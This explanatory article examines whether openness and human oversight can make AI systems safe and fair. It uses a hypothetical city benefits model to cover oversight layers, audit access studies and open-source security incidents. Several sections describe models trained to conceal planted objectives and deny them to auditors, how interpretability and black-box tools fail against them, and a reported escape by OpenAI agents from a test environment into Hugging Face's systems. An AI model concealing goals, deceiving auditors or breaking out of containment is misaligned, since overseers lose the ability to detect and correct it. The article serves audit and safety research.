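# Open-source AI with human oversight at each layer: what these checks can and cannot guarantee

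## What are openness and human oversight, and which layers do they cover?

Openness and human oversight are two safeguards for artificial intelligence (AI). Openness means publishing parts of an AI system so that people outside the organisation that built it can inspect, test and change them. Human oversight means giving people the task of watching a system and the power to step in when it goes wrong. A common proposal for making AI safe and fair is to combine the two, with developers publishing the system and people reviewing it at every stage, from the training data to appeals against its decisions.

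The case for combining openness with human oversight begins with the developer's own testers, who are few and mostly look for the faults they expect. Publication lets many more people look, including people with a reason to be suspicious. Some faults will still get through, particularly those that appear only in unusual cases, and a human reviewer can stop those before they hurt anyone.

A hypothetical city receives 20,000 applications for housing benefit a year and can investigate 1,000 of them. It downloads an open model, trains it further on the city's old case files, and uses it to score each new application for the chance of error or fraud. Investigators check the 1,000 applications with the highest scores, and each investigation delays payment by six weeks. An honest applicant who is wrongly given a high score may miss the rent, while a fraudulent applicant who is wrongly given a low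 score is paid without an investigation.

### The parts that a developer can publish

For ordinary software, openness mostly means that outsiders can read the source code, the instructions that programmers write. An AI model gets most of its behaviour from training, in which a program adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. An AI developer therefore has more than source code to publish, and can publish some parts and keep others. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that policymakers are wrong to place AI on a single scale from closed to open.

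The weights are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them and the code to run them can use the model without asking permission. Training code shows how the developer filtered the data and ran the training. Another part is the training data or, failing that, a description of them. Documentation usually includes a model card, which briefly describes what the model is for and where it performs badly. Evaluation results give the model's scores on tests. Nobel and colleagues add two parts that people tend to forget, the safety filters around a model and the logs a system produces in use.

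White and colleagues' *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) sorts 17 such components into three classes. The lowest class, Open Model, requires a developer to release the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and cards describing the model and the data. The middle class adds the training and testing code. Only the top class, Open Science, requires the datasets, so a model can be classed as open even if outsiders have seen none of its training data.

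An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever else the developer publishes. Open-source AI must meet a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, issued a separate definition for AI in October 2024. Under it, people must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. So that people can exercise those freedoms, the developer must also release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

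The last two columns below follow the Open Source Initiative's own comparison of the two kinds of release.

| Part | What an outsider can do with it | Weights-only release | Open-source AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, try test cases, adapt it | Published | Published |
| Training code | Check how the developer filtered data and trained | Withheld | Published |
| Training data | Look for skewed or missing records, retrain | Withheld | Published where the law allows |
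| Description of the data | Learn where the data came from and who chose them | Partial or absent | Full |
| Copies of the weights saved during training | Trace when a behaviour appeared | Withheld | Optional |

Few well-known models meet the stricter standard. When volunteers tested the definition, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, most of them research models. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Those models are old now, but models are still called open without meeting the definition. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), half of the ten most-used open models carry a licence that the initiative approves, but the initiative adds that this does not mean they meet its AI definition.

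### The dispute over training data

The most heated argument about the definition is over what developers may withhold. The initiative sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share data that they can legally pass on, and say where to get data that are public or for sale. They must describe data that nobody may share, such as patient records, in enough detail that, in the initiative's example, a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

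The security expert Bruce Schneier thought this made no sense. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, Schneier (2024) argued that a neural network's training data are its source code, so a system with secret data cannot be open source. He accepted that medical and similar models need some name, and suggested "open weights". Stefano Maffulli, the initiative's executive director, replied under the post that developers must release all the code and all the data they can legally share, and that Meta was fighting the definition rather than shaping it.

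Kühn (2024), of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that campaigns for software users' rights, objected in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* that without the training sets, the public cannot reproduce the process that produced the system. Kühn admitted not knowing whether freely licensed, public training sets are the only acceptable answer, and guessed that a good answer would take at least a decade. The Free Software Foundation, quoted in FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025), is stricter. It calls any system without free training data nonfree, but holds that using one may be excusable where the data are private for good moral reasons and the job is vital to society.

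The initiative replies that if open-source AI could use only open data, it would be a tiny niche, excluded from medicine and any other field where privacy or copyright law stops people from sharing data. It also argues that data are not source code, because practitioners who want to change a trained model don't generally start from the original data.

Others find the definition too strict. OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations' open-source offices, recorded the complaint that no top commercial release meets it, and that people have made thousands of variants of Llama without the training code. A member of Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used free operating system, wanted a stricter rule, and proposed in 2025 to bar models without their original training data from the project's main archive. Eight colleagues backed the motion in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025)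 before the proposer withdrew it. The definition also hasn't settled how people use the term "open source AI". A year on, Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open-source software, told FOSS Force (2025) that companies were still calling closed systems open source, and Amanda Brock of the industry group OpenUK said that OpenUK avoids the term where it can.

The weights are usually enough to adapt a model, as the Llama variants show, but usually not enough to find out why it went wrong. Suppose the city's old files record fraud only where investigators looked, mostly in two districts. The model will then score those districts high. An outsider with only the weights could discover the high scores but would have to guess at the reason; with the files, they could find it fairly quickly. But the city cannot publish the files, because they hold incomes, illnesses and family details.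 Outsiders will get a description at most, which is better than nothing, but they cannot check it against the records. The Free Software Foundation's example of a job vital to society is diagnosing disease; it would be harder to make that case for ranking benefit claimants for investigation.

### Human oversight and control

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. One or more people monitor the system and its outputs and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. Because oversight must be deliberate, a caseworker in the city who notices a strange score by chance does not count. The city has oversight only if it has given someone the job, the training and a position in the organisation from which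 to act.

Monitoring fails if the right information never reaches the reviewer, or if the reviewer overlooks or misreads it. For example, a caseworker may see a score without the reasons for it. Intervention fails if the reviewer lacks the authority, skill or will to act, or if no workable action exists at that moment. The caseworker may know the score is wrong but need a manager's signature to change it, and have forty files to clear by five o'clock. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

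They distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when the caseworker corrects one score. In systemic oversight, someone studies the system's behaviour over many cases and then retrains or redesigns it. In compliance oversight, people enforce laws and contracts, as when an officer orders retraining after a run of complaints.

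Real-time review comes in two forms. A reviewer in the loop approves each output before it takes effect, so no investigation opens until a caseworker has read the file and agreed. A reviewer on the loop watches the system run and steps in when needed, so investigations open automatically while a supervisor follows the daily figures, ready to stop the system. Approving every output may take more time than the city wants to spend. Supervising takes less, but some letters will have gone out before the supervisor notices anything odd. Even with a reviewer in the loop, if the caseworkers read only the 1,000 files that the model picked, the other 19,000 go unread, including any fraud cases that the model missed.

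Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, think that people use "oversight" to mean two different things. They call the first control, which acts before or while the system runs and aims to prevent failures. Examples are a hard limit in the software and a person who can halt an action in progress. They reserve "oversight" for the second, which either happens at the level of policy and management or comes afterwards. It is mostly meant to detect failures, repair them, or give people reasons to avoid the next one. Oversight can also help prevent harm, but only if it leads to some control. For example, if a tester finds a dangerous fault before launch, somebody still has to fix the fault or stop the launch.

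The boundary between oversight and control can move, as Manheim and Homewood point out. An inspector at the end of a production line either oversees the line or is part of it, depending on where management draws the system's boundary. Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" for both, but distinguishing them is a useful test for any proposed safeguard. If the city's audit committee meets twice a year and can only write reports, it has oversight without control, and a mistaken investigation will be over long before the committee reads about it.

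### The seven layers

People can check an AI system at seven stages, or layers: data, training, release, deployment, individual decisions, monitoring over time, and appeal. Publishing a model helps mainly with the first four. For the last three, reviewers depend on case files and logs held by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

At the data layer, the developer's staff look at samples of the records and at the labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give. They can drop records, correct them or collect more. The city's analysts do the same with the old case files. Outsiders can check the data to the extent that either party publishes or describes them. A skew that survives this check is hard to fix later. Further training does shift a model's behaviour, but much less precisely than editing a faulty line of code changes a program. Nobel and colleagues put it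 a little too strongly when they say that nobody can patch weights the way programmers patch code, and that a repair may mean retraining from scratch.

While a model trains, engineers review the code, the settings, the intermediate copies of the weights and the test scores, and they can change the settings or stop the run. An outsider who later finds a mistake in published training code has to either persuade the developer to act or retrain the model themselves. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) points out that few organisations have the resources to build highly capable models, so publishing code does not by itself enable everyone to build them.

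Release is the last point at which the developer has firm control over the model. Managers can review the finished system, its evaluation results and the findings of red-teamers, who attack a system on purpose to expose its weaknesses. They can then delay publication, order changes or keep the weights private. Once they publish the weights, they cannot take them back, and if they use open-source terms, they cannot forbid the city's use, since the first freedom is use for any purpose. But release also gives the outside public its first look at the model.

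The city then takes over as deployer. Its officials can see how the model performs on local cases if they test it, and having the weights on their own machines lets them do so without sending confidential files to a supplier. They have more power at this stage than at any later one, because they choose the cut-off score, decide whether a caseworker must approve each investigation, and can refuse to use the model at all. Further training on the city's files also changes the weights that the public inspected, so unless the city publishes its version, outsiders are examining a model that is similar but not identical to the one that scores people.

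The caseworker reviews individual decisions and sees one application at a time, with its score and perhaps some reasons for the score. The caseworker can override the score for that applicant and report a suspicion to a superior, but cannot change the model.

Monitoring means reviewing many cases together. Analysts, compliance officers or auditors look at scores by district, how often caseworkers disagree with the model, and how many investigations found anything. A year of files would reveal that one district gets twice the investigations for the same rate of fraud, which no single file would show. These reviewers can move the cut-off, ask for retraining or suspend the system if the city has given them that authority. The usual kind of openness helps little here. Nobel and colleagues observe that openness schemes rarely include logs, and that a system with published code and weights can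 still be a black box in use.

The last layer is the appeal, which the applicant starts. An appeals officer or tribunal sees one case and any evidence the applicant brings, which may be the first new information anyone has had since the model produced the score. The officer or tribunal can reverse the decision and order payment. Manheim and Homewood classify appeals as remedial, meaning they repair harm after it happens, and by then the six weeks may have passed. Only people who know that something went wrong and have the energy to fight it will appeal, and nobody appeals against a wrongly low score.

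### Fairness, accountability and guarantees

Fairness means that the city treats similar cases alike and that the model's mistakes do not fall more heavily on one group than another. It has several formal measures, which can conflict. Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain a decision, can be judged on it and must correct it if it is wrong. Oversight can support accountability but does not guarantee it. Even if the caseworker reviewed the file carefully, the applicant may find that no one is responsible for explaining or correcting the result.

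A guarantee is a result that holds in every case. Engineers achieve this in narrow settings. Manheim and Homewood cite a fuel-injection pump, which runs too fast for any human to supervise, so its designers set strict limits in advance and build them into the machine. That works because the designers know the system and the conditions it will meet. The city could similarly guarantee a small part of its process by having its software block any letter without a caseworker's recorded approval, but the software could not ensure that the caseworker had thought about the letter.

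Gaube and colleagues set a more modest goal for oversight, which is to make harm less likely and less severe. Suppose 200 of the city's 1,000 investigations would fall on honest people with wrong scores, but caseworkers catch 150 of these cases and appeals later rescue 20 more. That is a large reduction in harm and worth keeping. Thirty people still lose out, though, and a guarantee would have to bring that number to zero, both this year and next, even for applications unlike any tested before.

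## What can outsiders find when an AI model is open?

What outsiders can find depends first on what developers publish. The Center for Research on Foundation Models at Stanford University works with other universities to score large AI developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company names its main data sources or reports the computing power it used. In the latest edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), thirteen companies averaged 41 points out of 100, 17 fewer than a year earlier.

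Scores fell partly because the index changed. Its team made several indicators stricter, added new ones, and scored four companies for the first time, two of which (xAI and Midjourney) got 14 points each. But the new indicators applied to every company, and some companies' scores fell much more than others. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon lost 2 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Even AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, no longer discloses the computing power and energy figures it gave in 2024.

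Based on the published scores, the five developers with open-weight models averaged about 50 points and the eight with closed models about 35. Much of this gap is due to IBM, whose 95 points are the highest score in the index's history. Without IBM, the open average drops to about 39. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, average 30. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although anyone can download their models. Neither filed a report, so the index team had to collect the information itself, which may have lowered the two companies' scores. Meta did file a report and still finished in the bottom half.

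Training data is among the things companies disclose least. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of the data that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Some developers disclose more, such as a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of its national model. But someone who downloads a well-known open model should expect to get the weights without the data.

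### What each kind of access allows

An audit tests an AI system against a stated question, such as whether the city's benefit model gives similar applications from two districts similar scores. With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs and see the outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal computations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" for access to everything around the model, including the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

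An auditor who sees only outputs could write 500 pairs of applications that differ only in the address, submit them, and compare the scores. They could also run standard tests and try by hand to provoke mistakes. This can establish quite firmly that the model treats the two districts differently. It works less well for faults that nobody has thought of, because the auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible applications. An auditor who doesn't think to vary the number of children, for example, will miss a fault in how the model handles it.

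An auditor who has the weights can run the model on their own machine as often as their computing resources allow, without the developer seeing the questions. They can read the activations, which are the numbers the model computes between input and output, and look for a pattern that correlates with something the model should not use, such as nationality. They can also compute gradients, which show how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. A search program can use the gradients to move towards the inputs that produce the worst errors, whereas a black-box tester would have to guess. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability it seemed to lack comes back.

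With the training data, the auditor could trace skewed scores to their source, such as the city's lopsided fraud records. They could also check whether questions from a published test were in the training data, which would inflate the model's score on that test. With enough money, they could remove the suspect records, retrain the model and see whether the skew disappears.

The best-known discovery of this kind concerns LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to captioned images, which the German non-profit LAION published in 2022 and developers used to train image generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to images of child sexual abuse, more than a thousand of them confirmed. He had compared entries in the list with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned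 version the following year. Blankvoort (2025), in a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, notes that the openness of LAION-5B let outsiders audit the training data of many major image models. Nobody outside the company could have checked a private dataset this way. But openness did not ensure that anyone would check early. The list had been public for well over a year before Thiel's report, and developers had already trained models on it.

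### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing is too weak for a rigorous audit. Because testers cannot try every input, they rely on hunches about which inputs matter and tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. They also cannot study the parts of a system separately, so they may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations that rest on outputs alone are also often unreliable. Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants more scrutiny must give auditors more access, and that auditors should always state how much access they had.

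Cen and Alur are more favourable to black-box testing in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), calling it the minimum for an informative audit. They argue that it gives concrete evidence about the particular system, works regardless of the system's internal design, and carries fewer risks for the developer than deeper access. They also argue that the results faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice. The two papers are compatible, since a minimum need not be sufficient. They leave open how much each further step of access adds, and for which kinds of audit.

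Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) later took up that question in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They simulated audits with a probe, a small neural network that they trained to carry out the audit using the information available to the auditor. They varied how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor had, and how large the probe was, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

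| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting manipulated evidence | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, six hidden layers |
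| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

The fairness gap is the difference between the model's average predictions for two groups. If a model flags 30% of one group and 20% of another, the gap is 0.10. A larger probe reduced the average error in estimating the gap by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided that the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Seeing further into the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues' explanation is that the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so the auditor's main difficulty is getting enough of them. Their classifiers had only five input features, far fewer than any real benefits model, but the explanation should still apply to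 such models. The weights still help indirectly, because an auditor who has them can make unlimited queries, whereas a company that runs a closed model can limit queries or charge for them.

For the second task, the auditor submitted a query and the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose that input to be as close as possible to the real one while getting the opposite prediction. They measured the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however much data and computing power it had. On average across these amounts, seeing the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the layer nearest the input 0.05, and the middle layer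 almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

Nothing worked here without access. But those gains add up to only about 0.69, so even an auditor with a full view would, on average, rank about three pairs in ten wrongly. The result also means that Cen and Alur's point about faithful results holds only if the answers come from the model and query in question. An auditor who has downloaded the weights avoids this trick, because they run the model themselves and nobody else can swap the answers. They would still need to know that the city uses the same weights.

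The lie-detection task used true-or-false statements, with a hidden instruction for the language model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. On average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With no hidden layers and 3,000 conversations, the probe scored 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.92 it scored with one hidden layer and only 100 conversations. With one hidden layer and 3,000 conversations, it scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

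The gain from full access varied a good deal between models. It was 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies the probe could mostly detect from the text alone. A rule that bases the required level of access on tests of one model may therefore be wrong for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were missing from their training data. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied by picking a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the probe did no better than chance on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). More training data often lowered these scores slightly, perhaps because the probe learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. So even with full access, a lie detector that scores very well in the laboratory may be of little use against a kind of lie that nobody anticipated.

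On this evidence, Casper and colleagues are right about manipulation, mostly wrong about simple fairness measures, and partly right about lies, where reading a single internal layer gives nearly all the benefit. However, Goyal and colleagues tested only part of the argument. Their auditors read a model's internal layers but did not train it further or look at its training data. Their probes also learned from thousands of examples with known answers, and real auditors often have none.

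### Searching for a planted objective

In all three of those tasks, the auditor knew what to look for. Finding an unspecified fault is harder, and researchers at Anthropic tested this with an auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). They gave a model an objective, trained it to conceal that objective, and asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate.

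The objective concerned reward models, which developers often use to train chat models. A reward model scores answers as a stand-in for human raters, and it may have quirks that no human shares. The model in the game was first trained on invented documents describing 52 of these quirks, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. It then learned to exploit them, whatever the user wanted, and to deny doing so.

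*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the team that failed could use the model only through an online interface that returned its outputs, while the successful teams had access to the weights and the training data. Because these teams had both, the game doesn't show which one mattered. The data may well explain most of their success, since it included documents describing the quirks, which the teams could search. Someone who downloads a typical open-weight model would have no such documents.

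In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and published it with its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). A "model organism" is a model with a deliberately planted fault for researchers to practise on. They tried several techniques themselves rather than running a new game with teams. Before they trained the model to resist, an automated interrogator easily got it to admit its objective. Afterwards, it almost never confessed, even when the interrogator already had that information.

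They also tried two black-box tricks from the original game. One gets the model to write the user's next message, and the other gets it to complete a third-person description of "the assistant". In the original game, these revealed something about the quirks in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but they essentially failed on the rebuilt model.

The researchers then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. Among the twenty most active features, they found one that became active where the model was showing a quirk. This was a promising lead, but they already knew what to look for. The feature was also active on chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor without that knowledge might have ignored it. The researchers say they are unsure whether it would have helped a real team.

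*AuditBench* examines the same question in many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in 56 variants of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the variants not to reveal them. An AI agent, instead of human teams, investigated each variant 16 times with each set of tools and was allowed ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

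The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it used only ordinary conversation. Its three best tools were all black-box. The best, at 58.0%, had a helper model write many different text fragments for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format. When the helper model supplied the first words of the audited model's answers, the agent succeeded in 51.6% of attempts. White-box tools did worse than either. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the variants that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four points on variants trained harder not to confess. One tool, which pushed the activations towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3% because the audited models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed the false leads.

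At first sight this counts heavily against Casper and colleagues, but I would not go that far.

The agent used the white-box tools badly. In one case, the sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, a good clue that the model cheats on coding tests, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue. The best tools don't examine the model's internals, but they need more access than an ordinary chat window gives. The auditor has to drop the chat format or write the start of the model's answer, and anyone with the weights can do both.

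The hardest variants learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the tougher training against confession. No tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points on these variants, and the average success rate was 22.2%. Real faults may be even harder to find, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted theirs with a narrow round of extra training, which tends to leave readable traces in a model.

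White-box access has a clearer advantage when an auditor knows that something is wrong and wants to find the cause. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Nair (2026) audited models that estimate the cheapest way to run a power grid within its physical limits. A data file can describe the same grid in many ways, for instance by listing its junctions in a different order, and the model's answer should stay the same. Peng and Nair compared outputs and showed that it often did not.

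To find out why, Peng and Nair read the published code of one open model, GridSFM-Open, and replaced its intermediate values one group at a time. They traced the failures to an indexing bug and three questionable choices in how the program prepares its data. In one test, the replacement reduced the discrepancy score from about 30 to 0.00005. Some other discrepancies remained, and they have not tested a repaired model. Casper and colleagues complained that black-box auditors cannot study the parts of a system separately. Because the code was published, Peng and Nair could do this without the developer's permission.

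### Deep access without publication

A developer can give auditors deep access without making the weights public. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that lets auditors run any analysis they like on the model but prevents them from copying the weights. Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company, or under a contract that forbids them from sharing what they see.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that publication alone cannot establish trust in the most capable systems, because many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Companies already open their private accounts to financial auditors, who publish a conclusion that others rely on. Similarly, an AI auditor would examine the model's internals, the training process and the records of safety decisions, and would interview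 staff, which would provide much more information than downloading the weights.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An audit's conclusions should also lapse when the system changes enough to undermine them, which may take only days or weeks.

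Auditors usually get less access than an open model gives. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the access typical for each kind of auditor. A company's own teams have white-box access, trusted outside auditors see some of the internals, and independent researchers and civil society groups see only outputs.

Outside investigators can get very limited access to a closed model. OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers from the evaluation group METR, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices in August 2026. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They also could not query the main model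 involved, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model can at least query it.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses to show a model's internals, auditors could negotiate for more queries or more computing power instead. The study's results indicate that this would be a reasonable substitute for measuring a fairness gap, but a poor one for detecting manipulated evidence, where no number of queries made up for seeing only the predictions.

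Publishing the city's old case files would expose personal details, but the city could let a vetted auditor read them in its own offices, under a duty of confidence. Applicants would then have to trust an auditor whom the city had probably chosen and paid. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose such financial ties, and want rules that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. If the city published the model's weights, a sceptical applicants' group could hire its own expert to repeat the tests. The city could publish the weights, if they do not reveal personal details from the files, and let only vetted auditors read the files themselves.

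## What can stay hidden in an open model?

Supporters of open-source software have long argued that publishing code makes its faults easy to find. Eric Raymond, a programmer who studied how volunteers built the Linux operating system, gave the argument its best-known form in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." His longer version is that with enough testers and co-developers, almost every problem will be pinned down quickly and the fix will be obvious to someone.

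Raymond had in mind people who use a program and help build it. They report a crash because it interrupts their work. But someone has to search deliberately for security flaws and backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. A security flaw seldom interrupts anyone's work until an attacker exploits it, and whoever plants a backdoor tries to make sure it never interrupts anyone.

### The record in open-source software

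Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that websites use to encrypt their traffic. Part of OpenSSL answered a short test message by sending the same text back. If the sender claimed that the text was longer than it was, the server filled the rest of its reply with data from its own memory, which could contain passwords. According to Schneier on Security's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014), a German graduate student who volunteered on OpenSSL made the mistake in 2011, and a British consultant approved the change. The flawed version came out in March 2012 and ended up on about half a million websites.

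Neel Mehta of Google's security team reported the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL on 1 April 2014, and researchers at the security company Codenomicon found it independently two days later. Thousands of large companies had used the code over the previous two years, but "no one took the time to review the code after its release". The two discoveries suggest that the flaw was not very hard to find once skilled people looked, though their timing may be a coincidence. OpenSSL was then receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. After Heartbleed, a group of technology companies paid for two developers to work on OpenSSL full time.

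The backdoor in xz, a compression library used by most Linux systems, was deliberate. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, traces it back to October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless improvement. Lasse Collin maintained xz alone and called it "an unpaid hobby project". Several other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged him to hand the project over to someone else. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and by March 2023 was publishing releases. That month Jia Tan also arranged to receive the bug reports on xz from Google's automated testing service.

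In February 2024 Jia Tan added malicious code, disguised as test data, to the public repository. On affected machines, the code let the attacker run any command without logging in. The script that activated it was only in the release package, the bundle that Linux distributions download and build from. People who read the repository, as most reviewers would, saw the disguised files but not the script.

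Andres Freund, a software developer who said he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor about five weeks later because logins on a test system were using too much processing power. In Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, he timed a failed login at 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He could trace the delay to its source because the code was open, but he went looking because of the delay. When he found the backdoor, it had mostly reached pre-release versions of Linux, but a better-written one might have reached millions of machines.

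Flaws can survive far longer than these two did. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, many of them ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security. VentureBeat reports that two packets of data could crash any server running OpenBSD, and that human auditors and automated tests had both missed the bug. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* lists a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Anthropic, quoted by PC Gamer, said that every human reviewer and every fuzzer, a tool that tests a program with many unusual inputs, had missed it. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another free operating system, that let an outsider take over a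 server.

These are the most striking of several thousand findings, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical flaw lasts or how many flaws reviewers had already removed. But they count against Raymond's rule. Heartbleed could be blamed on a lack of reviewers, whereas OpenBSD had good reviewers who were looking for this sort of mistake.

Mehta, Freund and Anthropic could make these discoveries because the code was public and they needed no permission to examine it. But publishing code does not ensure that anyone will examine it, and some of those who did missed the flaw. AI tools may change this for ordinary code by making searches cheap. Anthropic's OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Attackers can search the same public code with similar tools. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic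 considered its model too dangerous to release and gave it to about 50 organisations instead.

### Why weights are harder to review than code

A programmer can read a line of code and ask what it is for. Heartbleed was caused by one missing check, which looked obvious in retrospect. But no line in the city's benefit model contains the rule "score these two districts higher". The rule is spread over many weights, each of which is also used in other calculations. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes such a network as a black box in which "no one can explain why a single number has its value".

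An open model also contains far too many numbers for a person to read. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.8 Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Reading one per second would take about 76,000 years, and the reader would still not know what the model does with an unusual application.

Researchers therefore rely on interpretability tools, which look for structure in a network's weights and activations. As the auditing experiments showed, these tools can give useful leads but often fail on models trained to hide something. In November 2026, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried giving the raw weights directly to a large language model. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without running any code, correctly named the video game that a network of 17,253 weights had learned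 to play. The group also asked Astra to improve a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, at mathematics. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

This is real progress, but still a long way from reviewing a large model. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the game network's inputs came with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". Three lines of ordinary code turned the first layer of weights into a picture from which a person could guess most of the games. The language model's main problem was that it tended to get stuck in loops, which was already noted in its documentation. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, repeated the game test with an open model, so the skill at least does not depend on one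 company's product. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that some of the eight MIT experiments cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

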